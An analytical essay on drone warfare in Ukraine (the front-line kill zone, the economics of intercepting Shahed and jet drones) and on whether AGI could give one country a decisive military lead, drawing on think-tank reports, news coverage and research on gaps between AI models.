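The kill zone is the belt along a front where drones find and strike nearly anything that moves. In Ukraine it extends roughly 10 to 20 miles on each side of a front more than 700 miles long, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026). Drones cause 75–85% of the casualties there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (June 2026).

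Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who monitors the war from Ukraine, told NPR that in many places Ukraine has fewer than 10 soldiers per mile. They hide underground in groups of two to four, and their main job is to watch. When they see Russian soldiers, they tell drone crews farther back, who hunt the Russians from the air. At 10 soldiers per mile, Ukraine could cover the whole front with about 7,000 people in forward positions.

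A line this thin has the kind of gaps that Liddell Hart described, and Russian soldiers walk through them. But drones watch the ground between and behind the positions, so a soldier who gets through still has 10 miles or more of kill zone ahead.

A major ground attack normally needs many soldiers and vehicles in one place. Lee said it was virtually impossible for either side to assemble a large force without the other detecting it and opening fire. Vehicles are especially easy to find, so troops often move on foot or by bicycle. Taras Myshak, spokesman for a Ukrainian brigade, described a group that took four hours to walk one kilometre because it had to hide whenever it heard a drone. Darkness gives little protection against thermal cameras, and Myshak thought moving at night was even more dangerous.

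The defenders face the same danger when they bring in food, ammunition and fresh troops. But a soldier who can stay underground for weeks moves much less than one who has to advance, so the attacker usually suffers heavier losses in the kill zone.

Neither army has a good defence against small drones. Ukraine neutralised more than 43,000 of them in October 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). NPR reports that Russia is expected to make more than 7 million drones this year, or nearly 600,000 a month. The comparison is rough, because many drones fail or are still in storage, but it suggests that Ukraine stops a much smaller share of small drones than of the long-range drones that attack its cities.

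### How fast the front moves

Russia's recent advances have been tiny for a front of this length. In August 2026 its forces seized or consolidated about 90 square kilometres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026). Spread evenly along the front, that would be an advance of about 80 metres. October was the second month in a row in which Russia lost more ground than it consolidated, according to the institute's findings reported in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026).

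Counts for November differ. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that the institute put Russia's net gain at just under 20 square kilometres. But *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Kostenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine won back 88 square kilometres and that Russia had a net loss. Analysts can easily differ by this much because they have to decide who controls areas where small groups from both armies are hiding.

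Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month. Armies tend to overestimate enemy losses, but even half that number would mean about 1,700 casualties for each square kilometre of net gain the institute reported.

Individual offensives are also slow. According to Ukranews, the Washington think tank CSIS calculated that Russian forces advanced 15 to 70 metres a day in several sectors, but 297 metres a day near Huliaipole. The offensive towards Pokrovsk was slower than the Allied advance on the Somme in 1916. At 70 metres a day, an army would need about 230 days to advance 10 miles, and the defender's drone crews could move back as it approached.

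Drones are only part of the reason the front moves slowly. Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive failed largely because of minefields and artillery, before small drones began causing most casualties. The front might therefore still move slowly without drones, but holding it would probably take more soldiers.

Drones can also help an army take ground. The Council on Foreign Relations says Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, largely because it had expanded its drone operations. Ukrainian drones now strike 30 to 100 km behind the front, and they have made some Russian supply roads unusable. Troops who run out of ammunition can't hold a position for long, however well they hide. But Russian units had also just lost access to Starlink, the satellite internet service they used to communicate, so Ukraine's advance is weak evidence for what drones can do against an army with working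 communications.

### Shaheds and cheap interceptors

Ukraine has also had to defend its cities against Shahed drones, the ordinary propeller-driven version of which Russia calls the Geran-2. *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, a November 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the contest developed.

By March 2025 Russia was launching 1,000 Geran-2s a week, along with decoys. Some flew low to avoid radar, and others flew so high that Ukraine had to use expensive missiles against them. Ukraine responded by adapting racing drones into interceptor drones, which radar operators direct to their targets. An interceptor first shot down an enemy drone in May 2025, seven months after Ukraine tested one of its main models, the Sting. That September, interceptors destroyed 150 of the 800 drones in a single raid.

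Russia kept changing the Geran-2. It added rear-facing cameras to spot interceptors and radio links that let the drones pass signals to one another. It also tried arming some with air-to-air missiles, which didn't work well.

In 2026 Ukraine began using interceptors on a much larger scale. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracked how many long-range drones Russia launched each week and how many Ukraine stopped. Interceptors flew nearly 55% more sorties in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. Russia launched 2,500 drones in the week of May 11–17, but Ukraine shot down a high proportion of them. Launches then fell noticeably.

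Harasym and colleagues conclude that Ukraine had gained the advantage. That seems right for the spring, although Russia may also have launched fewer drones because it was preparing to use a faster type. Interceptors have remained important since then. In the month to late November, one interceptor model, the Bullet, destroyed 1,200 Shaheds, according to Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026).

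### What it costs to stop a Shahed

Ukraine's interceptor drones cost about $3,000–5,000 each, and President Volodymyr Zelensky has put their average success rate at 68%. At that rate, Ukraine uses about 1.5 interceptors for each drone it destroys, at a cost of roughly $4,400–7,400. A Patriot missile costs around $4 million.

Many estimates put the cost of a Shahed between $20,000 and $50,000, but leaked documents suggest that Russia originally agreed to pay Iran about $193,000 for each one. The table uses the lowest and highest of these figures.

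| Weapon used against the Shahed | Cost per Shahed destroyed | If a Shahed costs $20,000 | If a Shahed costs $193,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 interceptor drone | $4,400 | 0.2 times the Shahed's price | 0.02 times |
| $5,000 interceptor drone | $7,400 | 0.4 times | 0.04 times |
| Patriot missile that never misses | $4 million | 200 times | 21 times |

An interceptor drone costs less than a Shahed, and a Patriot missile costs far more, whichever estimate is right. For the price of one Patriot missile, Ukraine could destroy more than 500 Shaheds with interceptors. Ukraine also needs its Patriots for ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones can't stop.

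With a success rate of 68%, a defender can destroy about 90% of drones by sending a second interceptor after each one that survives the first. Ukraine stops roughly that share of ordinary Shaheds, though it also uses guns, aircraft and jamming.

The calculation leaves out the cost of radars, crews and interceptors that never find a target. It also leaves out the damage from Shaheds that get through, which may far exceed the drone's price if one hits a power station. Decoys also make interception more expensive. According to the Ministry of Defence, Ukraine stopped 4,455 propeller-driven drones in October, including decoys and Gerberas, which are cheaper drones often used as decoys. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* implies that only about 2,200 of these were Shaheds. If the two counts are consistent, about half of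 the 4,455 drones were cheaper than a Shahed. Using a $5,000 interceptor on a simple decoy may cost Ukraine more than the decoy cost Russia.

### Jet-powered Shaheds

Russia responded to interceptors by using faster drones. It launched around 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym and colleagues. RUSI says cheap interceptors are very unlikely to catch them, because even a Geran-2 diving at 400 km/h was at the limit of what interceptors could catch. The share of drones that Ukraine stopped began to fall.

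In early 2025 analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms saw that Russia was about to move well ahead, but nobody acted on their warnings. Most work on air defence continued to focus on propeller-driven drones.

Ukraine has since reversed much of the decline in its interception rate. It stopped about 55% of jet drones in September, according to Zoria's *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026), and 66% in October. In the week of November 22–28, it shot down 871 of 1,126 jet drones (77%), according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). It stopped 91% of other drones that week.

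However, the number of jet drones that get through has fallen much less than these percentages suggest.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched per week | Share stopped | Jet drones not stopped per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | About 730 | 55% | About 330 |
| October | About 920 | 66% | About 310 |
| November 22–28 | 1,126 | 77% | 255 |

(The September row assumes that the published total of 2,730 launches covers the first 26 days of the month. The October launches are an estimate from the number of jet drones destroyed and the interception rate.)

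Between September and late November, the share of jet drones that Ukraine failed to stop fell by half, from 45% to 23%. But Russia launched about 50% more of them, so the number Ukraine failed to stop fell by only about a quarter. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia’s jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in the November week, Ukraine failed to stop 255 jet drones and roughly 70 drones of all other types.

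Stopping a jet drone also costs more. F-16 fighters account for 40% of the jet drones shot down, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on December 6, and the fighters are short of air-to-air missiles (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If that share also held in October, F-16s shot down nearly 1,100 jet drones that month. Using one modern Sidewinder missile for each, at roughly $450,000, would have cost about $480 million. The real figure is probably much lower, because F-16s can also use guns and cheaper guided rockets. Still, the defender has probably lost much of the price advantage it had against ordinary Shaheds.

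Ukraine is developing faster interceptors that should be cheaper to use than fighters. These interceptors depend on good communications, so a defence can suddenly get worse even if the enemy's drones don't improve. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that in November, new speed limits on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, caused problems for jet interceptors and for helicopter crews hunting Shaheds. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed.

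### How reliable are the interception rates?

All these rates come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons both to make the defence look effective and to stress how much more equipment it needs. Nobody outside the two armies can count every launch. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 Russian drones in night-time attacks in November and puts the share stopped at 82%. That fits the other figures fairly well, but the count probably relies on many of the same official reports. It also lists more missiles shot down than launched, so some of the underlying data must be wrong or incomplete.

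The gap between the 77% rate for jet drones in late November and the 91% rate for other types partly reflects how officials count. The first figure covers only drones that Ukraine shot down, while the second also includes drones it jammed. A jammed drone may crash in a field, but it may also hit a building that nobody aimed at.

Results from single raids can also be misleading. On September 30 Ukraine reported shooting down or jamming 84% of the jet drones in a daytime raid (NV, 2026, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*), but the average that month was about 55%. In late October the average was still close to 60%, although the rate in some attacks reached 80% (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says*). The weather, the route and the target all affect the result. In December Drapatyi said Ukraine could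 stop at least 80% of jet drones, which would be an improvement if he meant the average, but Ukraine had already reached that rate in some raids.

A high interception rate doesn't mean people are safe. Drapatyi called the 20% that aren't intercepted "a bloody awful situation". The United Nations found that Russia's war killed 95% more civilians in October 2026 than in October 2025, Fenbert reports. Ballistic missiles contributed to that increase, so drones alone don't account for it.

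### Spiderweb, Iran and Lebanon

Some of the best evidence that drones favour attack comes from Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 strike on parked Russian bombers. Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries and said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought the number was closer to 20, and that about half of those were destroyed. Even at $5,000 each, the drones would have cost less than $600,000 in total, a tiny fraction of the price of one bomber.

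The full cost of Spiderweb was higher, because Ukraine spent about a year and a half preparing it. The attack also depended on surprise. *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age*, by Benjamin Jensen, who directs the Futures Lab at CSIS, discusses the airfield attacks alongside the ideas of William McRaven, an American admiral who studied special operations. McRaven argued that a small force can briefly gain a decisive advantage over a larger one through surprise, speed and a simple plan. Russia could make a second attack harder by searching lorries and building shelters. Spiderweb is therefore better evidence of what an attacker can gain by striking first than of a lasting change in the cost of attack and defence.

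In the 2026 war, Iran responded to American and Israeli strikes by launching missiles and Shahed drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states. The defenders included some of the best-equipped forces in the world and stopped most of the drones, but some still hit energy sites and American positions. The drones did expensive damage but didn't stop the air campaign against Iran.

*Achieving Breakthrough* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Hezbollah has used small drones to do serious damage to Israeli forces in Lebanon. Israel has one of the world's most experienced armies and strong air defences, so poor equipment can't easily explain its losses. The Israeli troops were on Lebanese territory, and Hezbollah was trying to make it dangerous for them to stay. When its drones hit their targets, they helped the side that was defending the ground.

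Ukraine's own long-range drones are another success for attackers. In November one reportedly hit a target almost 3,000 km away. Russia says it shot down 15,848 Ukrainian drones that month, more than twice the number of Russian drones in Owl Insight's count. But Russia doesn't publish how many Ukraine launched, so we can't tell from this figure what share got through. Russia is so large that it has far more refineries and factories than it can defend well, like the defender with too many points to cover in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

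### Ukrainian drone crews against NATO units

The kill zone may exist because both armies are bad at manoeuvre. Russia lost many of its best-trained soldiers early in the war, and Ukraine has had to train new soldiers quickly. A modern Western army might break through.

Exercises suggest that it might not. In Estonia in May 2025, about ten Ukrainians played the enemy against an attacking NATO force of several thousand. In about half a day, they destroyed 17 armoured vehicles on paper and carried out 30 strikes on other targets, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. The NATO troops had made little effort to hide their tents and vehicles. A report that Dougherty cites, published in August 2026, describes a drill in which Ukrainian crews destroyed American armour so fast that the controllers had to revive units to continue. A Ukrainian team also defeated NATO forces in a Swedish war game.

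These results are a serious warning about how NATO units fight now, but weaker evidence of how those units would fight after a few months of war. Soldiers who had lost friends to drones would probably hide their vehicles, put up nets and bring jammers and interceptors. Exercises also leave out much of what an attacking NATO force would do first, such as bombing drone workshops and command posts from the air. And the umpires have to judge whether a simulated hit would have destroyed a tank.

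### Could swarms restore movement on the ground?

In *The Art of Swarming* (2026), Jensen accepts that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to concentrate forces, but argues that drone swarms can make attacking effective again if an army has a clear plan for how its forces will work together to achieve a particular aim. He considers how American forces might use swarms in Kaliningrad, the Baltic states and the South China Sea.

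The attacker's plan matters because numbers alone have not produced a breakthrough in Ukraine, where both armies have enormous numbers of drones. An attacking swarm might find and destroy the defender's drone crews, radars and jammers along a few miles of the front all at once, while ground troops moved through before replacements arrived. Nobody has shown that this works against a capable enemy. The defender's crews are underground and spread over many miles, so the swarm would have to find most of them quickly. The defender could also use swarms against the attacking drones and the troops behind them.

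Dougherty is more sceptical about using drones mainly as a new kind of artillery. He writes that American military leaders hope massed drone strikes will clear the way for armoured forces, but that armies in the First World War made their situation worse by a similar logic, trying to overcome machine guns and artillery with still more artillery. On the Somme, the British fired about 1.5 million shells in the week before they attacked, yet many Germans survived in deep dugouts and came out to fight. The bombardment also revealed where the attack would come and broke up the ground the infantry had to cross.

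Unlike a shell, a drone can follow a person into a trench and doesn't leave a muddy crater field behind. But defenders can still survive underground, and a long bombardment still warns them of an attack.

Dougherty's solution is for armies to think of some low-flying drones as unmanned ground vehicles that never touch the ground, and to build units that use them to get around and behind an enemy. He compares this to the change from horse cavalry to tanks. *Achtung Swarm*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, similarly proposes a "swarm maneuver group" that would use large numbers of combat drones for deep operations.

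Flying units could cross mines and trenches quickly, so they might solve part of the problem. Holding the ground afterwards would be harder, because drones have to land or recharge and can't search a cellar or guard prisoners very well. Ground robots could do some of this. Ukraine has already captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, though a city would be much harder to capture. Ground robots also have to cross the kill zone, where drones can see them as easily as they see other vehicles.

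Others, including Weisiger, expect the defender's advantage to last. So far, the ground war in Ukraine fits that view better than Jensen's. But the Western Front also fitted it in 1916, and armies there eventually learned to break through by combining infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft. Better tactics were only part of the reason they succeeded, since the German army was also exhausted by 1918.

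### What can these wars tell us about AGI?

Human pilots still fly most of the small drones in Ukraine, and most Shaheds fly to a target chosen before launch. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) argues that large Shahed raids are routinely mislabelled as swarms. They are mostly salvos, in which the drones are launched together but don't coordinate in flight. The raids are therefore good evidence of what cheap weapons can achieve through numbers, but weak evidence of how much coordination would add.

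A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American website on strategy, goes further and says there is "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere". It uses a very strict standard, under which a true swarm must act as one system and adapt intelligently at machine speed. By a looser standard, the small groups of Ukrainian drones that divide up an attack among themselves already count as swarms. But no recent war has tested hundreds of drones that plan together.

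The wars are more informative about what happens when both sides have similar technology, and the claim about AGI depends on that condition. Each side copied or countered the other's improvements, and neither kept a large advantage for long. About five months after Russia's first large wave of jet drones, Ukraine shot down 77% of those launched in one week. If AI could design a new interceptor in days, Ukraine might respond much faster, but Russia might also develop its next drone much faster.

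RUSI gives a reason to expect less acceleration than that. It argues that the jet drones, which many people saw as an example of fast adaptation, came from years of industrial strategy and engineering. A country can't improvise jet engines as quickly as software. An AGI might help design a better engine, but someone would still have to build the factory, test the engine and train crews to launch the drones. Better forecasting wouldn't necessarily have helped Ukraine either, because its analysts had already predicted the problem and officials hadn't acted on it.

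AGI could also ease both armies' shortage of people. RUSI describes a race to find enough crews for interceptor teams. If one person could supervise 20 interceptors instead of flying one, Ukraine could defend more places with the soldiers it has. The same technology would let Russia fly more drones over the front. More drones on both sides would probably make the kill zone deeper, which would make it harder for either army to advance.

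The biggest reason for caution in drawing lessons from the ground war is that the kill zone stops people partly because armies value their soldiers and can't replace them quickly. If an attacker sent 1,000 ground robots at $20,000 each and lost 900, the losses would cost $18 million, which a large country could easily afford. Losing 900 soldiers for one village would be a disaster for most armies. The robots would need to be intelligent enough to fight in buildings, repair one another and keep going without a radio link, which today's machines can't do reliably. If AGI made that possible, attackers could accept losses that now stop them. Defenders could use robots too, and would still need to move less to hold their ground, but the slow advances in Ukraine would be a much poorer guide to the result.

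## Could AGI give one side a decisive military lead?

If two countries at war both had AGI of similar quality, each could use it to plan, coordinate drones and redesign weapons. The outcome would still depend on numbers, terrain, cost and whether the available weapons make it easier to attack or to defend. If only one country had AGI, it might win whether it attacked or defended. The outcome would then depend on how far ahead it was and how long its lead lasted.

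Real cases may fall in between, because two countries could have equally good models but very different amounts of computing power. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, ask whether a country with ten times as much computing power as its rival could make discoveries decisively faster. Nobody knows, but that country could run roughly ten times as many copies of the same AGI.

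### How long are the leads today?

One way to measure a lead is to find out when the leader's models first matched a rival model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) made a similar estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The research group Epoch AI has compared Chinese and American models since 2023.

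| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The lags differ partly because they were measured with different tests. DeepSeek's model was only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose, while CAISI also used some that are not public. Lags also vary by subject. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability when it came out, but it scored only 32.2% in a British and American government assessment of hacking ability. The best US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

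A lead of a few months can make a big difference on hard tasks. On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so if DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

These figures could understate the real leads. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But a lead can also disappear quickly, because a rival might steal the model or train its own on the model's answers. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, says it took years to follow the first hydrogen bomb but might take perhaps three months to follow an AI model.

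### Is that long enough to build a force?

A lead of eight months is plenty of time to rewrite software for existing weapons. The teams in the US Air Force's second planning trial built useful tools in two weeks. Eight months is barely enough to introduce a new kind of cheap drone. Ukraine's Sting interceptor took about seven months to go from testing to first shooting down an enemy drone, and Ukraine needed most of another year to use interceptors on a large scale. Eight months is far too short to develop a new class of warship or to field lasers, which the Pentagon plans to do within three years.

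An AGI could shorten weapons design, but the armed forces would still have to buy the weapons, train people to use them and change their plans. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the US government is slow to adopt them, and that China might start later but adopt them faster. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues by comparing AI to a feast served to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

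Horowitz also doubts that there will be a single moment when AGI arrives. If AI improves gradually, the follower keeps getting systems almost as good as the leader's, and a lead of a few months may never be worth much. A small lead is much more valuable if AI's abilities jump suddenly, or if AI starts to speed up its own development.

### RAND's "wonder weapon"

The best-known version of the argument for a decisive lead comes from RAND. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee a summary of a paper written with Joel Predd. The first of the five problems is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives a large advantage to whoever gets it first. The example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company whose next model could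 do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people.

There is some evidence that AI can develop cyberattacks cheaply. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. But published fixes reveal where the flaws are, so this was easier than finding unknown flaws in a military network. The result also shows how quickly such abilities spread beyond the leading companies.

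Weisiger agrees that AGI would be most likely to far outperform people in cyberwar, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Russia has had every reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine and has not disabled the country. The most important systems are often air-gapped, meaning not connected to outside networks, and Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AGI to get around that. Air gaps can sometimes be crossed. The Stuxnet program reached air-gapped machines at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB stick, and damaged centrifuges, but this only delayed the nuclear programme.

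Defenders would also use AI. According to ScienceBlog, Burdette and colleagues think AI could eventually help cyber defence more than attack by writing software with fewer flaws. A country that fell eight months behind would have less of this help, and it couldn't rewrite all its old software at once. Attackers might also target its AI security tools, since taking one over could give them access to the whole network.

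RAND does not predict a wonder weapon. The second problem Mitre lists is a slower shift in military power. On this problem, Mitre argues in the testimony that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it.

### A century of research in ten years

A stronger argument for a decisive lead is that AGI could speed up all military research, including research on AI itself. Two forecasts, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, describe how this could widen a small lead. If AGI made research ten times as fast, an eight-month lead would equal almost seven years of progress at the old rate. The other side would also speed up once it reached AGI, but it might already have lost a war by then.

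A month's lead in AI already seems to be worth more than it used to be. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained about 14 points a year on its index of general ability from September 2024. At that rate, four months would be worth less than 5 points. But Epoch AI also found that in 2026 open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best models, which suggests that progress has sped up.

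Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made what was once a century's worth of progress, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. They also list better stealth coatings, codebreaking and batteries as possible breakthroughs with military effects.

In a February 2026 paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues found few good measurements of how much AI speeds up science. Microsoft's chief executive has said that the company wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down if accurate predictions let researchers keep using wrong theories for longer. The paper presents both views fairly, although OpenAI benefits if governments believe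 AI is decisive. The case for faster science has become stronger since the paper appeared. Still, an army can't use a better battery until a factory can make it.

### Faster answers to each countermeasure

In Ukraine, a new weapon usually works well until the other side learns to counter it. Suppose the defender needs 20 weeks to find a countermeasure, roughly as long as Ukraine took to deal with most of Russia's jet drones. If the attacker also needs 20 weeks to produce the next version, its weapons work well about half the time. If an AGI cuts the attacker's time to 2 weeks, its weapons work well for 20 of every 22 weeks, or 91% of the time.

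If the defender also gets AGI and needs only 2 weeks, the share falls back to 50%. Each weapon becomes obsolete ten times as fast, but neither side gains an advantage. A large difference in how fast the two sides adapt is therefore a good reason to expect the faster side to win, but it is weak evidence about whether attack or defence is easier.

The advantage is greatest where a software update is enough, and much smaller where the next version needs new hardware, such as a jet engine. Some countermeasures, such as concrete roofs, also work against almost any version of a drone, however good its software.

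### How fast can factories grow?

Even an excellent drone designed by AGI would win few battles if a country could build only ten of them. Russia's recent output shows how quickly a country can increase production without AGI. Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and that Russia made more than 1.5 million in 2024. Russia is expected to make more than 7 million in 2026. If these figures are roughly right and comparable, output grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2024 and would then double about every 11 months through 2026.

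That is extremely fast, but most of these drones are small and use parts that civilian industry already made. The rate is close to an earlier record, set with much more complicated machines. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling production about once a year.

Suppose two countries start with the same drone output, and each one's output begins doubling at regular intervals once it has AGI. The table shows how many times as many drones the leader is making as the follower when the follower gets AGI.

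| Leader's head start | Output doubles every 11 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 6.3 times | 256 times |

If output grows at the recent Russian rate, an eight-month lead gives the leader 1.7 times its rival's output. Under Lanchester's square law, a force 1.7 times as large is nearly three times as strong. That is a serious advantage, but it might not be enough to overrun well-prepared defences. If output doubled every month, the same lead would almost certainly be decisive.

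Monthly doubling would need something like the robot factories in *AI 2027*, where AI directs robots that build more robots. The robots would have to do nearly every job in the supply chain, including mining, refining and making computer chips. If they could make everything except the motors, production could grow only as fast as the supply of motors. An AGI could find substitutes for some scarce materials. Germany did something similar during the First World War, when the Haber-Bosch process helped it make explosives without imported saltpetre, but it still had to build the chemical plants.

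The country with the best AI may not have the most factories. American companies have the leading models, while China makes most of the world's small drones and many of their parts. Suppose the follower starts with ten times the leader's output. Even if the leader's output doubled every three months, it would need about ten months to catch up, which is longer than an eight-month lead.

Production limits make a sudden victory through AGI unlikely if the victory depends on new hardware. They are much weaker evidence against a lead that lasts five or ten years. They also matter less if AGI can make existing weapons far more effective with new software.

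### Can AI find everything?

An army that could find every enemy vehicle might not need many new weapons. Christian Brose, head of strategy at the arms company Anduril, has argued that hiding may become almost impossible as the world turns into "one giant sensor", according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026). The kill zone in Ukraine supports his view for anything that moves in the open.

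Geist and Blumenthal argued nearly the opposite in *Military Deception* (2019). They proposed that AI could run "fog of war machines", software that plans deception automatically, and RAND took up the idea in its 2026 report. Such a machine could coordinate decoys and false radio traffic, and move real forces while no satellite is overhead. It could also reveal a few real vehicles to make the decoys around them more believable.

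The machine could learn to make better fakes through a contest between two programs, in which one produces false sensor readings, the other tries to detect them, and each learns from the other. The hiding side has an advantage because it knows which of its vehicles are real and can collect unlimited data on them, while the searching side has to learn from whatever examples the enemy lets it see.

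RAND's mathematical argument is about combining data from many sensors. Suppose two radars each detect ten vehicles, and software must work out which detections belong to the same vehicle. There are about 3.6 million ways to match them, but standard methods find the best one quickly without trying them all. With a third sensor, there are about 13 trillion ways and the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method always finds the best match quickly.

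NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many cases are easier. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. In 2006 researchers found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points. RAND's argument therefore shows that more computing can't guarantee finding an army when the enemy makes the problem as hard as possible, but not that an AGI would usually fail.

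Good approximations are also less useful for finding targets than for planning deliveries. A delivery route that is 1% too long wastes a little fuel, but if software matches 99 out of 100 vehicles correctly, the one it gets wrong could be a missile launcher that it has mistaken for a decoy.

A lack of information is probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power. If a decoy and a real launcher look identical to every available sensor, even a perfect AGI can only guess. It could send a drone for a closer look, but the enemy might shoot the drone down or have hundreds more decoys.

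Deception still works in wars with many satellites and drones. Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready*, gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine hid its drones in lorries. Hiding helped the attacker in that operation, so better hiding doesn't always favour the defender. Geist and Blumenthal expect AI to make deception more important without consistently favouring either attack or defence.

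A lead in AI is worth less when the other side can hide its forces. A country several months behind could still hide some of its forces using cheap decoys, tunnels and older software, and the leader would have to find enough of those forces to win.

### Why perfect intelligence can still lose

Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of its battles, because capable enemies learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. A clever attacker may predict the choice if the defender always reasons the same way, but if the defender tosses a coin, even a perfectly intelligent attacker will pick the open road only half the time.

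Choosing which road to defend by coin toss protects the defender only while the result stays secret. If the attacker's drones detect troops moving north, the attacker can go south. An AGI might also organise enough drones to attack along both roads, or find a third. Randomness therefore limits what an attacker can gain from prediction, but not from better reconnaissance or a stronger force.

A side can also lose often and still win overall. In 2017 the poker program Libratus lost many hands to four leading professionals, but after 120,000 hands it was about $1.8 million ahead in chips. If an army has a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent skirmishes, it has about a 98% chance of winning most of them. A war of many small engagements therefore gives an AGI a better chance of turning a modest advantage into victory.

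A single great gamble doesn't give one side a decisive military lead. Weisiger's example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on misleading the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had understood sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes, they might have cut off the German army. An AGI could perhaps have identified the best gamble available to Germany, but that gamble could still have failed.

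Pruet and colleagues describe a case in which a little more intelligence could produce a sudden advantage. Suppose moving an army's supplies to a new port looks good for the next five decisions but leads to disaster at the sixth. A planner who looks only five decisions ahead will fall into the trap, while one who looks six ahead can avoid it or set it for an opponent. In war, though, each further step is harder to predict, because machines break and people do unexpected things.

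Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots, especially when it is new. An enemy who found one could exploit it repeatedly, so the 101 skirmishes would no longer be independent. The army using the AGI might lose most of them before anyone fixed the problem.

### Could AI find hidden nuclear weapons?

Zweibelson (2026), in *The Future of War and the Arrival of Techno-Eschatology*, presents AGI as an asymmetric weapon that would surpass nuclear weapons. Weisiger thinks nuclear weapons would still protect a country's core interests, because they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, partly because a threatened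 country can use decoys, move its weapons at random and develop other ways to deliver them.

The odds in a disarming strike are heavily against the attacker. Suppose a country has 200 hidden launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
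| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

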